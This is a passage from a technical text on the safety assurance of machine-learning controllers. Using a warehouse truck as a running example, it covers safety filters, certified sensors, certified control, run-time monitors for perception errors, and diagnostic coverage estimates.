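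*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training a controller with a safety filter in place need not reduce its performance in the long run. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which blocks an action only if it would take the machine out of the largest set of safe states in which it can remain indefinitely. It also assumes that training starts in that set, that the machine's dynamics never change, and that the same filter stays in place after training.

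A controller trained according to the last requirement has no reason to avoid unsafe commands. In *FAITH* (2026), for example, the controller's reward contains no safety term. Alshiekh and colleagues observe that if the controller receives the normal reward whenever the shield replaces its choice, unsafe choices are likely to be part of the best policy. Punishing these choices discourages them but doesn't guarantee that they disappear, so the shield has to stay on in either case.

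Suppose the truck approaches racks 20 times an hour and the filter develops a hidden fault. A controller that relies on the filter to brake would hit the next rack, about three minutes later. A controller that has learned to slow down by itself, and fails to do so once in 1,000 approaches, would drive for 50 hours on average before hitting a rack, so a test of the filter at the start of every shift would probably reveal the fault first.

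The safety claim is the same in both cases because it rests entirely on the filter. But the second truck has lost a margin that the claim didn't include and that might have saved it. Its developers can recover some of this margin by penalising the filter's interventions during training, then counting them in service. They also have to retest the controller whenever the filter changes, even if the new filter is safer, because the controller learned to drive with the old one.

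Some researchers train the filter as well. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a learned function judges whether a command is safe, and a learned fallback takes over if a search finds no safe alternative. This may produce capable robots, but it removes the reason for using a filter in a safety function, because the filter now needs the same evidence that the learned controller lacks.

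## When the supervisor itself has to perceive the world

A supervisor can enforce a truck's speed limit with a wheel sensor, but to enforce "no person in the path" it must detect whether a person is there, which is the task the truck's designer wanted machine learning for. ASTM defines unassured data as data that the assured parts of a run-time assurance system may not directly use and trust. A neural network's output that the aisle is empty is unassured data. The system's input manager may combine several poor sensors to get better data, but a wrong output that looks plausible still passes the input manager's checks.

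*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) points out that the Simplex architecture pairs the complicated controller with a simple one but has no simple counterpart for the software that turns raw sensor data into objects. Both controllers therefore depend on that software. Giving the supervisor its own neural network doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can specify that network either.

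### When two situations look the same

Suppose the truck's scanner gives the same readings for two pallet posts as for the legs of a person standing in front of the pallet. The truck should drive on for the posts and stop for the person. But the supervisor receives only the readings, so it must do the same thing in both cases, however good its algorithm is. If it lets the truck drive on, the truck may hit the person, and if it stops the truck, the truck never picks up a pallet.

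Control theorists have known this observability argument since the 1980s. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, extend it to noisy sensors, whose readings in two situations may overlap without being identical. For an action that is safe in one situation and dangerous in the other, they prove that:

missed hazards + needless stops + δ ≥ 1

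The first term is the probability that the supervisor allows the action when it is dangerous, and the second is the probability that it blocks the action when it is safe. δ measures how well the readings distinguish the two situations. It is 0 if every reading is equally likely in both and 1 if no reading can occur in both.

The paper is a draft, but its proof is short enough to check by hand. In the harmless situation, the supervisor allows the action with probability 1 minus the rate of needless stops. Changing to the dangerous situation lowers this probability by at most δ, so the supervisor misses the hazard with probability at least 1 minus the rate of needless stops minus δ.

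For example, suppose a monitor tries to tell legs from pallet posts by their width. Measured leg widths average 12 cm and post widths 10 cm, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Then δ is 0.68, so the two error probabilities must add up to at least 0.32. The designer can only choose how to divide them:

| Monitor stops the truck for anything wider than | People missed | Pallets refused |
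|---|---|---|
| 8.3 cm | 1 in 10,000 | 96% |
| 11 cm | 16% | 16% |
| 12.3 cm | 62% | 1% |

The truck's target allowed the second part to let through at most 1 in 10,000 of the detector's misses. If the designer holds this monitor to the same limit, the truck can hardly ever pick up a pallet. For the monitor to miss only 1 person in 10,000 and refuse only 1 pallet in 100, the two averages would have to be about six standard deviations apart instead of two.

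Repeating the measurement helps only if each reading provides some information that helps distinguish the situations. For a common model of sensor noise, Wan and colleagues show that their upper limit on δ grows with the square root of the number of readings.

The designer can get around the limit without solving the recognition problem. They can rule out the dangerous situation in advance, for example by fencing off the pallet area, or choose an action that is safe in both situations, such as creeping forward at 0.3 m/s behind a contact strip. If no such action exists, the supervisor can hand over to the backup. The designer can also install a different sensor, for which δ may be larger.

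### Certified presence sensors

The most direct way to get assured data is to measure something that needs no interpretation. A safety laser scanner sends out pulses of light, times their return, and trips if anything reflects them from inside a set area. The IEC 61496 standard sets design and testing requirements for protective sensors such as light curtains and laser scanners. Scanners certified to it are commonly used in SIL 2 functions.

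In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) consider it enough, for a mobile robot in an ordinary industrial setting, to compare the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle the laser detects. The truck's supervisor makes the same comparison.

The certificate covers only what the scanner measures, though. Suppose the truck's scanner sweeps a single horizontal plane 20 cm above the floor. It detects the legs of someone standing and the knees or feet of someone kneeling, even if the learned detector misses them. But the beam passes under a load that sticks out of a rack at a height of 1.2 metres, and over a hole in the floor, so the scanner detects neither. In both cases the readings are the same as for a clear aisle, so δ is 0. If the supervisor always lets the truck drive down clear aisles, it will also always let the truck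 drive into the load or the hole.

A second scanner can detect holes in the floor. Suppose the designer mounts it at the front of the truck, 1.5 metres up, and tilts it so that its beam meets the floor 4 metres ahead. Over a flat floor it should measure √(1.5² + 4²) = 4.27 metres. If there is a hole 30 cm deep, the beam travels a fifth further before it hits the bottom, and the reading rises to 5.13 metres. An unexpectedly long reading therefore indicates a hole, and the truck can stop in time because it needs only 1.6 metres. A wet floor can reflect the beam away so that no light returns, which looks like a very deep hole, so the truck will also stop for some puddles.

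The tilted beam works less well for the overhanging load. The beam is at the load's height of 1.2 metres only 0.8 metres ahead of the truck, so the scanner detects the load at that distance. By the earlier formula for a fixed obstacle, the truck can stop within 0.8 metres only at speeds up to about 1.28 m/s. The designer can slow the truck, add a third scanner at the height of the loads, or fit bars to the racks to keep loads from sticking out. Somebody has to identify each hazard of this kind, and each needs its own measurement.

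### A simpler algorithm for the same scene

A single plane reveals too little on a road. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) keeps neural networks for driving and adds a conventional algorithm that looks for obstacles the networks have missed. If the algorithm finds one on a collision course, the car brakes. The team chose to address missed obstacles after examining four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control. According to the public investigation reports, the systems had failed to detect an obstacle or had disregarded it.

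Bansal and colleagues first narrow the task. To avoid hitting an obstacle, a car needs to know how far away it is and have a line on the road that it must not cross, but it doesn't need to know what the obstacle is. Underestimating the distance only makes the ride less comfortable, but overestimating it is dangerous, so that error needs a strict limit. The car can ignore anything completely hidden behind a detected obstacle, because avoiding the obstacle in front also avoids whatever is behind it. Engineers can write a specification for this narrower task, which they can't do for recognising a pedestrian.

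The algorithm uses lidar, a laser scanner that measures in many planes at once. It follows each vertical column of readings outward from the car, calculates the slope between successive points, and marks an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees. The slope is 0 degrees on a flat road and 90 degrees between two points on an upright surface. If two beams hit the same upright surface, the slope goes from 0 to 90 degrees in two steps. At least one step must be 45 degrees or more, so the algorithm always detects the surface.

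This lets the designer calculate which obstacles the algorithm is certain to find. A beam that points down at an angle ξ from a lidar at height H is at a height of H − D tan ξ at a horizontal distance D. Suppose the lidar is 2 metres up and its beams are half a degree apart. At 20 metres, the two lowest beams that clear the ground are at heights of 7 and 25 cm, so the algorithm finds any upright obstacle at least 25 cm high. At 40 metres, the obstacle must be at least 60 cm high.

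The detection range D then sets a safe speed. With deceleration a and latency L:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Bansal and colleagues calculate a limit of 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h, for the back of a saloon car in their simulator. They assume a latency of 0.01 seconds, although the worst times they measured for detection and fault handling add up to almost 0.05 seconds. The longer latency lowers the limit only slightly, to 17.4 m/s.

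The guarantee depends on several conditions. The air must be clear, because haze cuts the lidar's range to about a tenth and dense fog cuts it to about a hundredth. The obstacle must reflect the beam and be wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means about 17 centimetres at 75 metres for the lidar studied. At least one beam must meet the ground in front of the obstacle, so very close objects need other sensors. The proof of collision avoidance also covers only obstacles that stand still or move away, which leaves out a pedestrian walking towards the car.

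Bansal and colleagues tested the detection algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision and were not too close for the lidar. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected and left 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to the algorithm splitting one vehicle in two. They concluded that the algorithm had missed none of the obstacles.

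The miss rate is therefore either 0 or 2.2%, depending on whether the reader accepts the reclassification. The reasons for it are plausible, but an assessor would want somebody else to repeat the inspection. Even 0 misses in 7,565 observations would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 2,500, and only if the observations were independent. They aren't, because the same vehicle appears in many successive images. The geometric proof is stronger evidence, and the test is mainly useful for checking that real scenes meet the proof's conditions.

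In 2,400 simulated runs, the team compared normal driving, immediate braking and driving with the networks' detections suppressed. Below the calculated speed limit, suppressing detections led to the same outcomes as braking immediately. Above the limit, suppressing them led to more collisions.

Two weaknesses remain. The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the ground, but not the later steps that remove noise and group points into objects. Those steps reduce false alarms, but a mistake in them could remove a real obstacle. The designer must verify them too, or leave them out and accept more needless stops. The algorithm also withdraws its braking command once the neural networks detect the obstacle, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues defend this by noting that swerving to avoid a deer, for example, might cause a worse crash. The truck's safe state is standing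 still, so its supervisor should brake whether or not the learned component has detected the person.

### Making the learned component supply the evidence

Jackson and colleagues argue that a supervisor with its own simplified perception can't be simple enough to verify while also intervening only when necessary and preventing collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions. In falling snow, for example, a simple monitor that brakes whenever a few lidar points are close will brake for snowflakes, but if it ignores a few close points, it may miss a motorcycle. Software that distinguishes snow from motorcycles could avoid both errors, but it is much harder to verify.

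One solution leaves the difficult work to the unverified controller, which must submit a certificate with each proposed action, containing sensor readings that show the action is safe. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose among them but cannot invent or alter them. A small checker then decides whether the certificate is good enough. The design relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it.

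A lidar reading shows that nothing solid stood between the sensor and the point where the light was reflected, because the light travelled in a straight line. The controller removes the readings it attributes to snow and submits the rest to the checker as a certificate. The checker tests whether the remaining points all lie beyond the stopping distance, span the whole cross-section of the lane, and have small enough gaps between them. If so, any object larger than the gaps would have blocked at least one beam. If the controller mistakes a motorcycle for snow and removes its points, it leaves a large gap, and the checker rejects the certificate.

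For the truck, suppose the cross-section is 1 metre wide and 2 metres high, and the largest permitted gaps are 5 cm sideways and 10 cm vertically. The certificate then needs about 21 × 21 = 441 points. Jackson and colleagues measured 1.4 milliseconds for signing and verifying 100 points with a secret shared between sensor and checker, so 441 points would take about 6 milliseconds. They would take over 2 seconds with RSA signatures, a common public-key method. At full speed, the checker must also require the 3.7 metres calculated earlier for a person walking towards the truck, not just the stopping distance.

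The checker in the experiment had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries, and the researchers proved it correct by hand. They tried it on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The car could drive through the confetti, and the checker rejected the certificate when they made the controller filter out the cables. The system on the car did not include the signatures. The researchers don't report how often they repeated these trials, so the experiment shows the idea can work but gives no failure rate.

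The certificate rules out only objects that exceed the permitted gaps in both width and height, so a thin pole or a horizontal bar may go undetected. It also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock. If the controller fails to produce a good certificate for a clear road, the car brakes unnecessarily. Jackson and colleagues consider this reasonable but admit that it becomes a problem where stopping is risky.

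In *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, Roßbach and Leuschel (2023) applied the method to camera images of three similar German shunting signs. One means stop, and the other two mean the train may proceed. Each sign contains two semicircles, set at an angle that differs from sign to sign. A neural network finds a sign and classifies it, then a conventional program checks whether the image contains two matching shapes at the right angle. Roßbach and Leuschel tested three sizes of network on 28,283 generated images containing 43,638 signs.

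| Network | False detections without the check | With the check | Correct detections without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 | 2 | 25,514 | 21,714 |
| Small | 3,545 | 3 | 26,790 | 22,831 |
| Medium | 5,944 | 0 | 22,728 | 20,460 |

The check removed nearly all the false detections and between 10% and 15% of the correct ones. This suits signs that let the train proceed, because a false detection may cause an accident, while rejecting a genuine sign only causes a delay. For a stop sign, a false detection only causes a delay and rejecting a genuine sign may cause an accident, so a train that ignored every stop sign that failed the check would be less safe than one without the check. The check also can't find signs that the networks missed, which were 39% to 48% of all signs. The designer should therefore make the train stand still by default and require evidence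 only for moving.

The images also favour the check somewhat, because they were made by distorting a few sign pictures and pasting them onto railway scenes. Real signs may be dirty, bent or half hidden.

A controller may submit one certificate after another until one passes, which is a problem for the sign checker but not for the lidar checker. With signed lidar points, every certificate that passes has the required density. The sign check uses tolerances, which a wrong image can meet by chance. Wan and colleagues calculate that, if errors are independent, a test with a 5% chance of accepting a dangerous proposal has a 40% chance of accepting at least one of ten and a 92% chance of accepting at least one of fifty. A designer who knows only the error rate for a single attempt must therefore limit the number of attempts.

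### Needing to perceive less

A supervisor can also remain safe when its measurements don't identify which of several situations it is in. Wan and colleagues describe a general method in which the supervisor keeps a set of all the situations that its measurements don't rule out, and allows an action only if it is safe in every one of them. Better sensors make the set smaller and give the learned controller more freedom. Poor sensors reduce performance but not safety, as long as the set contains the true situation.

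Suppose the scanner reports something 2 metres ahead, with an error of up to 5 cm. It may be a rack, or a person about to walk towards the truck at 1.6 m/s. With a latency of 0.3 seconds, the truck could pass the test for a rack at its full speed of 2 m/s, but the limit drops to just over 1 m/s if the truck must also be safe for the person. The supervisor does not recognise people, so it slows the truck for every rack.

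The remaining risk is the probability that the true situation ever falls outside the set, plus any risk the design analysis leaves. This probability is easy to underestimate. If a designer describes the situation by 13 independent quantities and gives each a range with 95% confidence, the probability that all 13 are within their ranges is 0.95¹³, or 51%. Wan and colleagues also require the guarantee to hold however the controller behaves. Data collected with one version of the truck's controller may not be enough, because the next version may steer into places where the sensors work less well.

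Restricting the operating area can remove almost all need for perception. If a fence surrounds the trucks' aisles and a certified light curtain guards each entrance, the supervisor only has to stop the trucks when something crosses a curtain. Engineers can assure this function with ordinary methods. But people and trucks can no longer share the aisles, and somebody has to check that nobody is inside before the trucks restart.

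### Is learned perception in the supervisor unavoidable?

Ferreira and colleagues hold that some essential perception tasks can be solved only with machine learning. They give the example of emergency braking, where a car should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser signal doesn't distinguish the two, and stopping for everything would make the car nearly unusable. A conventional monitor can't interpret raw camera pixels either. They therefore advise designers to monitor the learned perception function itself.

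Bansal and colleagues would answer that a car can avoid an obstacle without classifying it. Their system intervenes only when the networks have missed something on a collision course, so it doesn't brake for everything. This answers part of the objection. Pedestrians and vehicles differ partly in speed, which a conventional algorithm can measure over successive scans. But speed doesn't distinguish a pedestrian standing still at the kerb from a post, and only the pedestrian might step into the road. A supervisor that allowed for every post doing so would slow the car constantly. Other hazards, such as a red traffic light, have no useful geometric description.

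Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, take a position between these two. They start from the classical assurance principle that engineers must understand a critical component's behavior almost completely. Because they consider this infeasible for machine learning, they argue that designers should trust learned components as little as possible and guard them with simpler systems, some of them conventional and highly assured. They contrast this dependability perspective with a "trustworthy" one, which seeks assurance for the learned components themselves.

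However, they accept that many guards, such as those of a self-driving car, can hardly perceive their surroundings without machine learning, so designers need both perspectives. When a guard depends on learned perception, they propose limiting trust in it through diversity, several layers of defence, explanations, and very narrow operating conditions that they call micro-ODDs. None of these gives the guard the kind of evidence that a laser scanner has. Adding a second learned channel or a detector of unfamiliar inputs also raises the question of how often it fails together with the first channel.

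The disagreement is therefore mostly about which machines can safely treat every object alike. A warehouse truck can, because it is slow, it can stop safely, and its owner controls the racks and the floor. A car on a public road probably can't do so for every hazard, but its designer can still reserve learned perception for the decisions that need it.

The truck's designer can do this by letting the learned detector add stops but never cancel the scanner's. If the camera detects an overhanging load, the truck stops earlier. If it misses the load, the truck behaves as it would without the camera. If the detector could also mute the scanner by reporting a pallet, the safety claim would again depend on the detector.

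## Detecting at run time that a learned component is wrong

A designer who does let a neural network mute the truck's scanner near pallets will want a monitor that detects when the network is wrong. But the right answer isn't available at run time, and a monitor that could reliably work it out would make the network unnecessary. The monitor therefore has to rely on indirect signs of error.

### Three targets for a monitor

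Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, classify monitors by what they are meant to detect.

An ODD monitor checks whether the machine is inside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is specified to work. For the truck, these might be dry, well-lit aisles. The monitor mostly applies explicit rules to measured quantities such as position or brightness, so engineers can verify it with ordinary methods.

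An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether an input differs from the training data, which can happen even when the machine is within its ODD. For example, the warehouse may issue hooded thermal suits that appear in none of the training images.

An out-of-model-scope monitor tries to detect inputs on which a particular model errs. For example, the truck's detector may miss kneeling people even if its training images include plenty of them. A retrained detector makes different mistakes, so its developers have to test the monitor again and perhaps rebuild it.

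### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows that a network can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones. Many researchers have concentrated on unfamiliar inputs, assuming that a network does well on data like its training data and badly on the rest. In the paper, one network labelled 93.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, and 80.4% after the researchers had brightened them by a factor of two. A monitor that rejected all the brightened photographs would discard about four right answers for every wrong one. It would also accept the ordinary photographs that the network got wrong.

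To measure the second problem, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution monitor. They combined familiar test images with each of 27 sets of unfamiliar ones, ran two types of network on each combination, and used the known labels to reject every unfamiliar image and accept every familiar one. When the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object the network had never learned, the monitor still accepted more than 7% of the network's errors in most runs. It accepted a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

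The share also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 images from the truck's camera are unfamiliar, and the detector errs on half of these and on 1% of the rest. It makes 50 errors on unfamiliar images and 99 on familiar ones. A perfect out-of-distribution monitor flags all 100 unfamiliar images, so it catches only 50 of the 149 errors, and half of its alarms are needless.

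Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that developers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. The choice of measure also affects which monitor looks best. Of the six real monitors in their study, the one that caught the largest share of errors did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images.

### How a detector computes its score

Most detectors compute a single number for each input and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold, but they differ in what the number measures.

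The simplest number a monitor can check is the network's own confidence. A classifier's last layer produces a value for each class, and the softmax function converts these values into positive numbers that add up to 1. The monitor rejects the answer if the largest of these numbers is below a threshold, such as 0.7. This check requires almost no extra computation, but networks can be highly confident and wrong. If a detector misses a person completely, the monitor may have no confidence value to check.

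A distance-based monitor uses features, the numbers that one of the network's inner layers produces for an image. Developers store the features of the training images. At run time, the monitor computes the features of the new image and measures how far they are from those of, for example, the fifth-nearest training image. A version that needs less storage and computation keeps only the smallest and largest values of each feature, which define a box, and raises an alarm if a new value falls outside it. Guérin and colleagues found that building the box without the training images that the network got wrong raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with little change in the share of alarms that were justified.

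An autoencoder is a network trained to compress an image into a short code and rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar images well, so a large difference between the original and rebuilt pixels suggests that the image is unfamiliar. In their survey of safety monitors, Ferreira and colleagues warn that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features. The images that an autoencoder rebuilds badly may therefore not be the ones on which the detector fails.

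A consistency monitor compares successive images, since real objects don't vanish and reappear from one image to the next. If the truck's detector reports a person in the first, second and fourth images but not in the third, the monitor counts one gap. It raises an alarm when there are too many gaps in a second. The monitor can't catch the error when the detector misses a kneeling person in every image, because there is no gap to count.

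Developers can also train a second model to predict the detector's errors. They run the detector on labelled images, mark each image in which it missed somebody, and train the second model to predict the mark. The score is the predicted probability of a miss. This score estimates the chance of an error directly, but the second model is also learned and may not recognise kinds of error that were absent from its training data.

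### What the threshold costs

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a model of this type to recognise when a lidar detector had missed a road user in the corridor ahead of a car. The model receives statistical summaries of the detector's inner layers for four successive frames spanning 1.5 seconds. The test data contained 918 frames with a miss and 5,101 without one. The table applies the reported rates to these frames.

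| Frames with a miss that the monitor catches | False alarm rate on the other frames | Misses let through | Good frames rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 459 | about 1,220 |
| 80% | 50.2% | 184 | about 2,560 |
| 90% | 64.2% | 92 | about 3,270 |
| 95% | 75.9% | 46 | about 3,870 |

To catch 95% of the misses, this monitor would have to reject three quarters of the good frames. That is better than rejecting frames at random, which would lose 95% of the good ones, but a car could hardly drive with so few good frames left. Catching 99% of the misses would mean rejecting more than nine tenths of the good frames.

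Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using four frames instead of one raised the monitor's AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. The detector's own confidence scored only 0.436, which is worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, and so are more likely to include one that the detector is very sure about. They present their monitor as a warning signal that needs little computation and should not support a safety claim by itself, which is consistent with these results.

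### Three monitors on a runway

Dario and colleagues tested all three types of monitor on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others.

The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the limits of a normal approach, such as a roll of at most 10 degrees. The out-of-distribution monitor measured four properties of each image, including brightness and the number of edges, and rejected values that were extreme compared with those of the training images. The out-of-model-scope monitor drew boxes around the features of correct detections.

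The network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images, by a strict standard for how closely its outline had to match the runway. The last two columns are calculated from the reported figures.

| Monitor | Errors caught, as a share of all images | Correct answers rejected, as a share of all images | All images rejected | Share of the errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 23% |
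| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% | 20% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 6.6% | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 40.8% | 48% |

A monitor that rejected 20% of the images at random would catch about 20% of the errors. By this standard, the ODD and out-of-distribution monitors did little better than chance, while the out-of-model-scope monitor did about twice as well. With all three in place, the network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted (10.5 out of 59.2), compared with 20.2% without any monitor.

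This comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, which is mainly meant to keep the network in conditions where its developers have tested it. Dario and colleagues also deliberately chose a simple out-of-distribution method. The combined result is weak evidence for their interpretation that the monitors complement each other, because three monitors that rejected images at random would also catch more errors together than any one alone.

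A second experiment showed that how strange an image looks is a poor guide to how badly the network will do on it. The experiment added fog, noise, blur and excessive brightness to the test images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image, while the out-of-model-scope monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of the images. Medium fog raised the network's error rate only to 26.1%, but the out-of-distribution monitor rejected correct answers on 58.7% of all images. One medium blur nearly doubled the error rate to 38.6%, and the out-of-distribution monitor caught errors on only 6.0% of all images.

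Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors which reject so many good images are not yet adequate for safety-critical systems.

### Progress since 2021

An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021), had even more discouraging results. It tested three monitors, based on reconstruction error, boxes around feature values and confidence, on 79 datasets of noisy, altered or unfamiliar images, and concluded that none was more accurate than a random monitor.

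Individual results varied widely. On a correlation scale from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (random) to 1 (always right), the reconstruction monitor scored 0.81 for traffic signs in heavy snow and −0.28 for the same signs in heavy fog. On familiar signs, the classifier scored 0.96 alone and between 0.50 and 0.64 with any of the monitors added. The classifier was a small, traditional network, so these figures don't carry over to current systems, but false alarms remain the main problem.

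Newer monitors that learn from the detector's errors do better on familiar data. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares the features of a person detector with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network trained without labels. It trains another network to convert both sets of features into vectors of 64 numbers that point in similar directions unless the detector has missed somebody. Two random 64-dimensional vectors are nearly always close to perpendicular, so nonsense inputs should trigger an alarm by default.

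The detector alone found 64.3% of the people in the test images. With the monitor's threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with only about 65% for three older out-of-distribution methods. The detector still missed about one person in six in the accepted images. On unfamiliar material such as drawings, paintings and bad-weather photographs, the average was 34.2%, barely ahead of the 32.8% for a simple distance-based monitor. A designer therefore shouldn't expect the improvement to hold when the warehouse changes.

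*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the ODD into situations, such as "rainy, night", and estimates the detector's performance in each from data collected in operation. It doesn't raise an alarm for individual images. While these data are being collected, the component can run in shadow mode, so its outputs have no effect on the machine.

In a test on road images, a detector found 65.3% of people overall and 65.0% on clear days. In fog at dawn or dusk, 5 of 22 observations were successes, and the estimated rate was 25% because the method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure (6 out of 24). The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but it gives the designer a reason to exclude fog from the operational design domain (ODD) or collect more data on it. If fog is excluded, a conventional visibility sensor could enforce the restriction.

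The estimates depend on assigning each observation to the right situation. If developers wrongly recorded 22 clear-day observations as foggy, the foggy estimate would rise from 25% to about 44%. Herd and colleagues found the same effect in simulations, strongest where data were scarce.

### What the system should do on an alarm

According to Ferreira and colleagues, most studies of these monitors don't address what the system should do after the monitor detects a problem. A simpler backup controller often depends on the same learned perception, so many systems instead brake hard, which can be dangerous on a motorway, or hand control to a driver, who may not react in time. Sometimes a backup sensor can replace the faulty input, or software can remove haze from the image before the network tries again.

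Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, design a monitor whose output determines how the vehicle responds. They add haze and blur to images of road signs at many combinations of strength, measure the sign classifier's accuracy at each, and train the monitor to recognise which accuracy band an image's condition belongs to. Above 70%, the vehicle drives normally. Between 40% and 70%, it limits its speed, which gives it more time to collect images. Below 40%, it stops or hands over control. The bands are only examples, and an accuracy of 70% would be far too low for a safety function. The monitor estimates average accuracy in the current conditions, so it won't detect that the classifier has misread a particular sign on a clear day.

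When the truck is picking up a pallet, the network may indicate that only the pallet is ahead. If the monitor flags that output as unreliable, the truck can leave its scanner active, stop short and call a worker. Suppose the network wrongly classifies the approach as clear 1 time in 1,000 and the monitor catches half of these errors. If every alarm comes before the truck mutes its scanner, the rate of wrongful muting falls to 1 in 2,000. If four out of five alarms come too late, it falls only to 0.9 in 1,000. If the alarm only lights a lamp on the unmanned truck, the rate stays at 1 in 1,000. Diagnostic coverage therefore includes only failures that the monitor detects in time for the system to respond.

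Earlier warnings would help. Yatbaz and colleagues found that a version of their monitor predicted misses half a second ahead about as well as it recognised current ones, and only slightly less well 1.5 seconds ahead. Part of this performance may reflect misses that had already begun and then continued.

The machine also has to be able to make the response often and still do its job. If the truck's camera takes ten images a second and the monitor wrongly rejects 5% of them, the truck gets a false alarm every two seconds on average. Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms but delays the response, as it did with dust in the scanner's beam. The owner can also store the rejected images and retrain the network on them, which may make the next version safer but doesn't protect anyone during the current approach.

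## Estimating how many dangerous failures a monitor catches

A monitor that catches half of a detector's errors in time halves the danger, but a safety claim usually needs a much higher fraction, and an assessor will ask where the figure comes from. The IEC 61508 term for this fraction is diagnostic coverage. Engineers devised it for hardware, where they can calculate it from a list of the ways parts fail. For a learned component they have to measure it, which requires many dangerous failures.

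### Coverage from a list of failures

Diagnostic coverage is the rate of dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect, divided by the rate of all dangerous failures:

DC = λ_DD / (λ_DD + λ_DU)

Here λ_DD is the rate of detected dangerous failures and λ_DU the rate of undetected ones. To find them, engineers list how each part can fail, look up how often it fails in that way, and work out which failures the diagnostics would reveal. For the truck's brake circuit, with invented rates, the list might look like this:

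| Dangerous failure | Rate per billion hours | Does the self-test find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Relay contact welds shut | 50 | Yes |
| Control wire touches the supply voltage | 30 | Yes |
| Output transistor stays on | 15 | Yes |
| Brake spring breaks | 5 | No |

A self-test that finds 95 out of every 100 dangerous failures has a coverage of 95%. IEC (2010) gives a fuller worked example in part 6 of the standard. The failures counted are specific physical events. For a gas detection system, the undetected dangerous failures Lundteigen lists include a detector that gives no output and a control node that fails to generate its signal.

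Detection helps with hardware because somebody can repair the part before the next demand. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives a single channel's probability of failure on demand as its dangerous failure rate multiplied by the average time a failed channel remains unrepaired. Suppose a relay fails dangerously once in a million hours, technicians test it once a year, and a repair takes 8 hours. Without a self-test, a fault stays hidden for half a year on average, and the probability is about 0.0044. A self-test that immediately finds 90% of the faults lowers it to about 0.00045.

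A learned detector's miss begins and ends within one encounter, so this interval doesn't exist. Nobody can find and repair the miss beforehand, and the monitor has to catch it while the truck is approaching the person.

The detector has no list of failure causes and their rates either. Its developers can write down "misses a person", but to calculate coverage they would need the conditions that cause the misses, such as kneeling, hooded suits or low sun, and a rate for each. Training doesn't produce such a list, nobody could tell when one was complete, and the rates would change at the next stocktaking.

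### The coverage the truck needs

Suppose the truck again relies on its camera detector, which causes 0.01 dangerous failures an hour, and the designer adds a monitor that applies the brakes whenever it catches a miss. To meet the truck's target, the monitor needs at least 99.99% coverage, meaning it misses at most 1 in 10,000 of these failures.

The tables in IEC 61508 grade diagnostic techniques as low, medium or high, which correspond to coverage of 60%, 90% and 99%. A designer normally can't use them to claim more than 99%. With that figure, the truck would still have 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 dangerous failures an hour, ten times the upper limit for SIL 1. The tables are also about techniques such as memory tests and comparisons between processors, so they are not evidence that a monitor watching a neural network achieves 99% coverage.

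Testers have to estimate the monitor's coverage, the fraction of dangerous failures it catches, by counting. If they present it with n independent dangerous failures and it catches them all, they can claim with 95% confidence that its coverage is at least c, provided cⁿ is no more than 0.05. This takes about 3/(1 − c) failures, by the same calculation as for the detector's own test.

| Coverage to show | Dangerous failures needed, all caught | Natural operation at 0.01 failures an hour |
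|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 2,900 hours |
| 99% | 299 | 30,000 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 300,000 hours |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 3 million hours |

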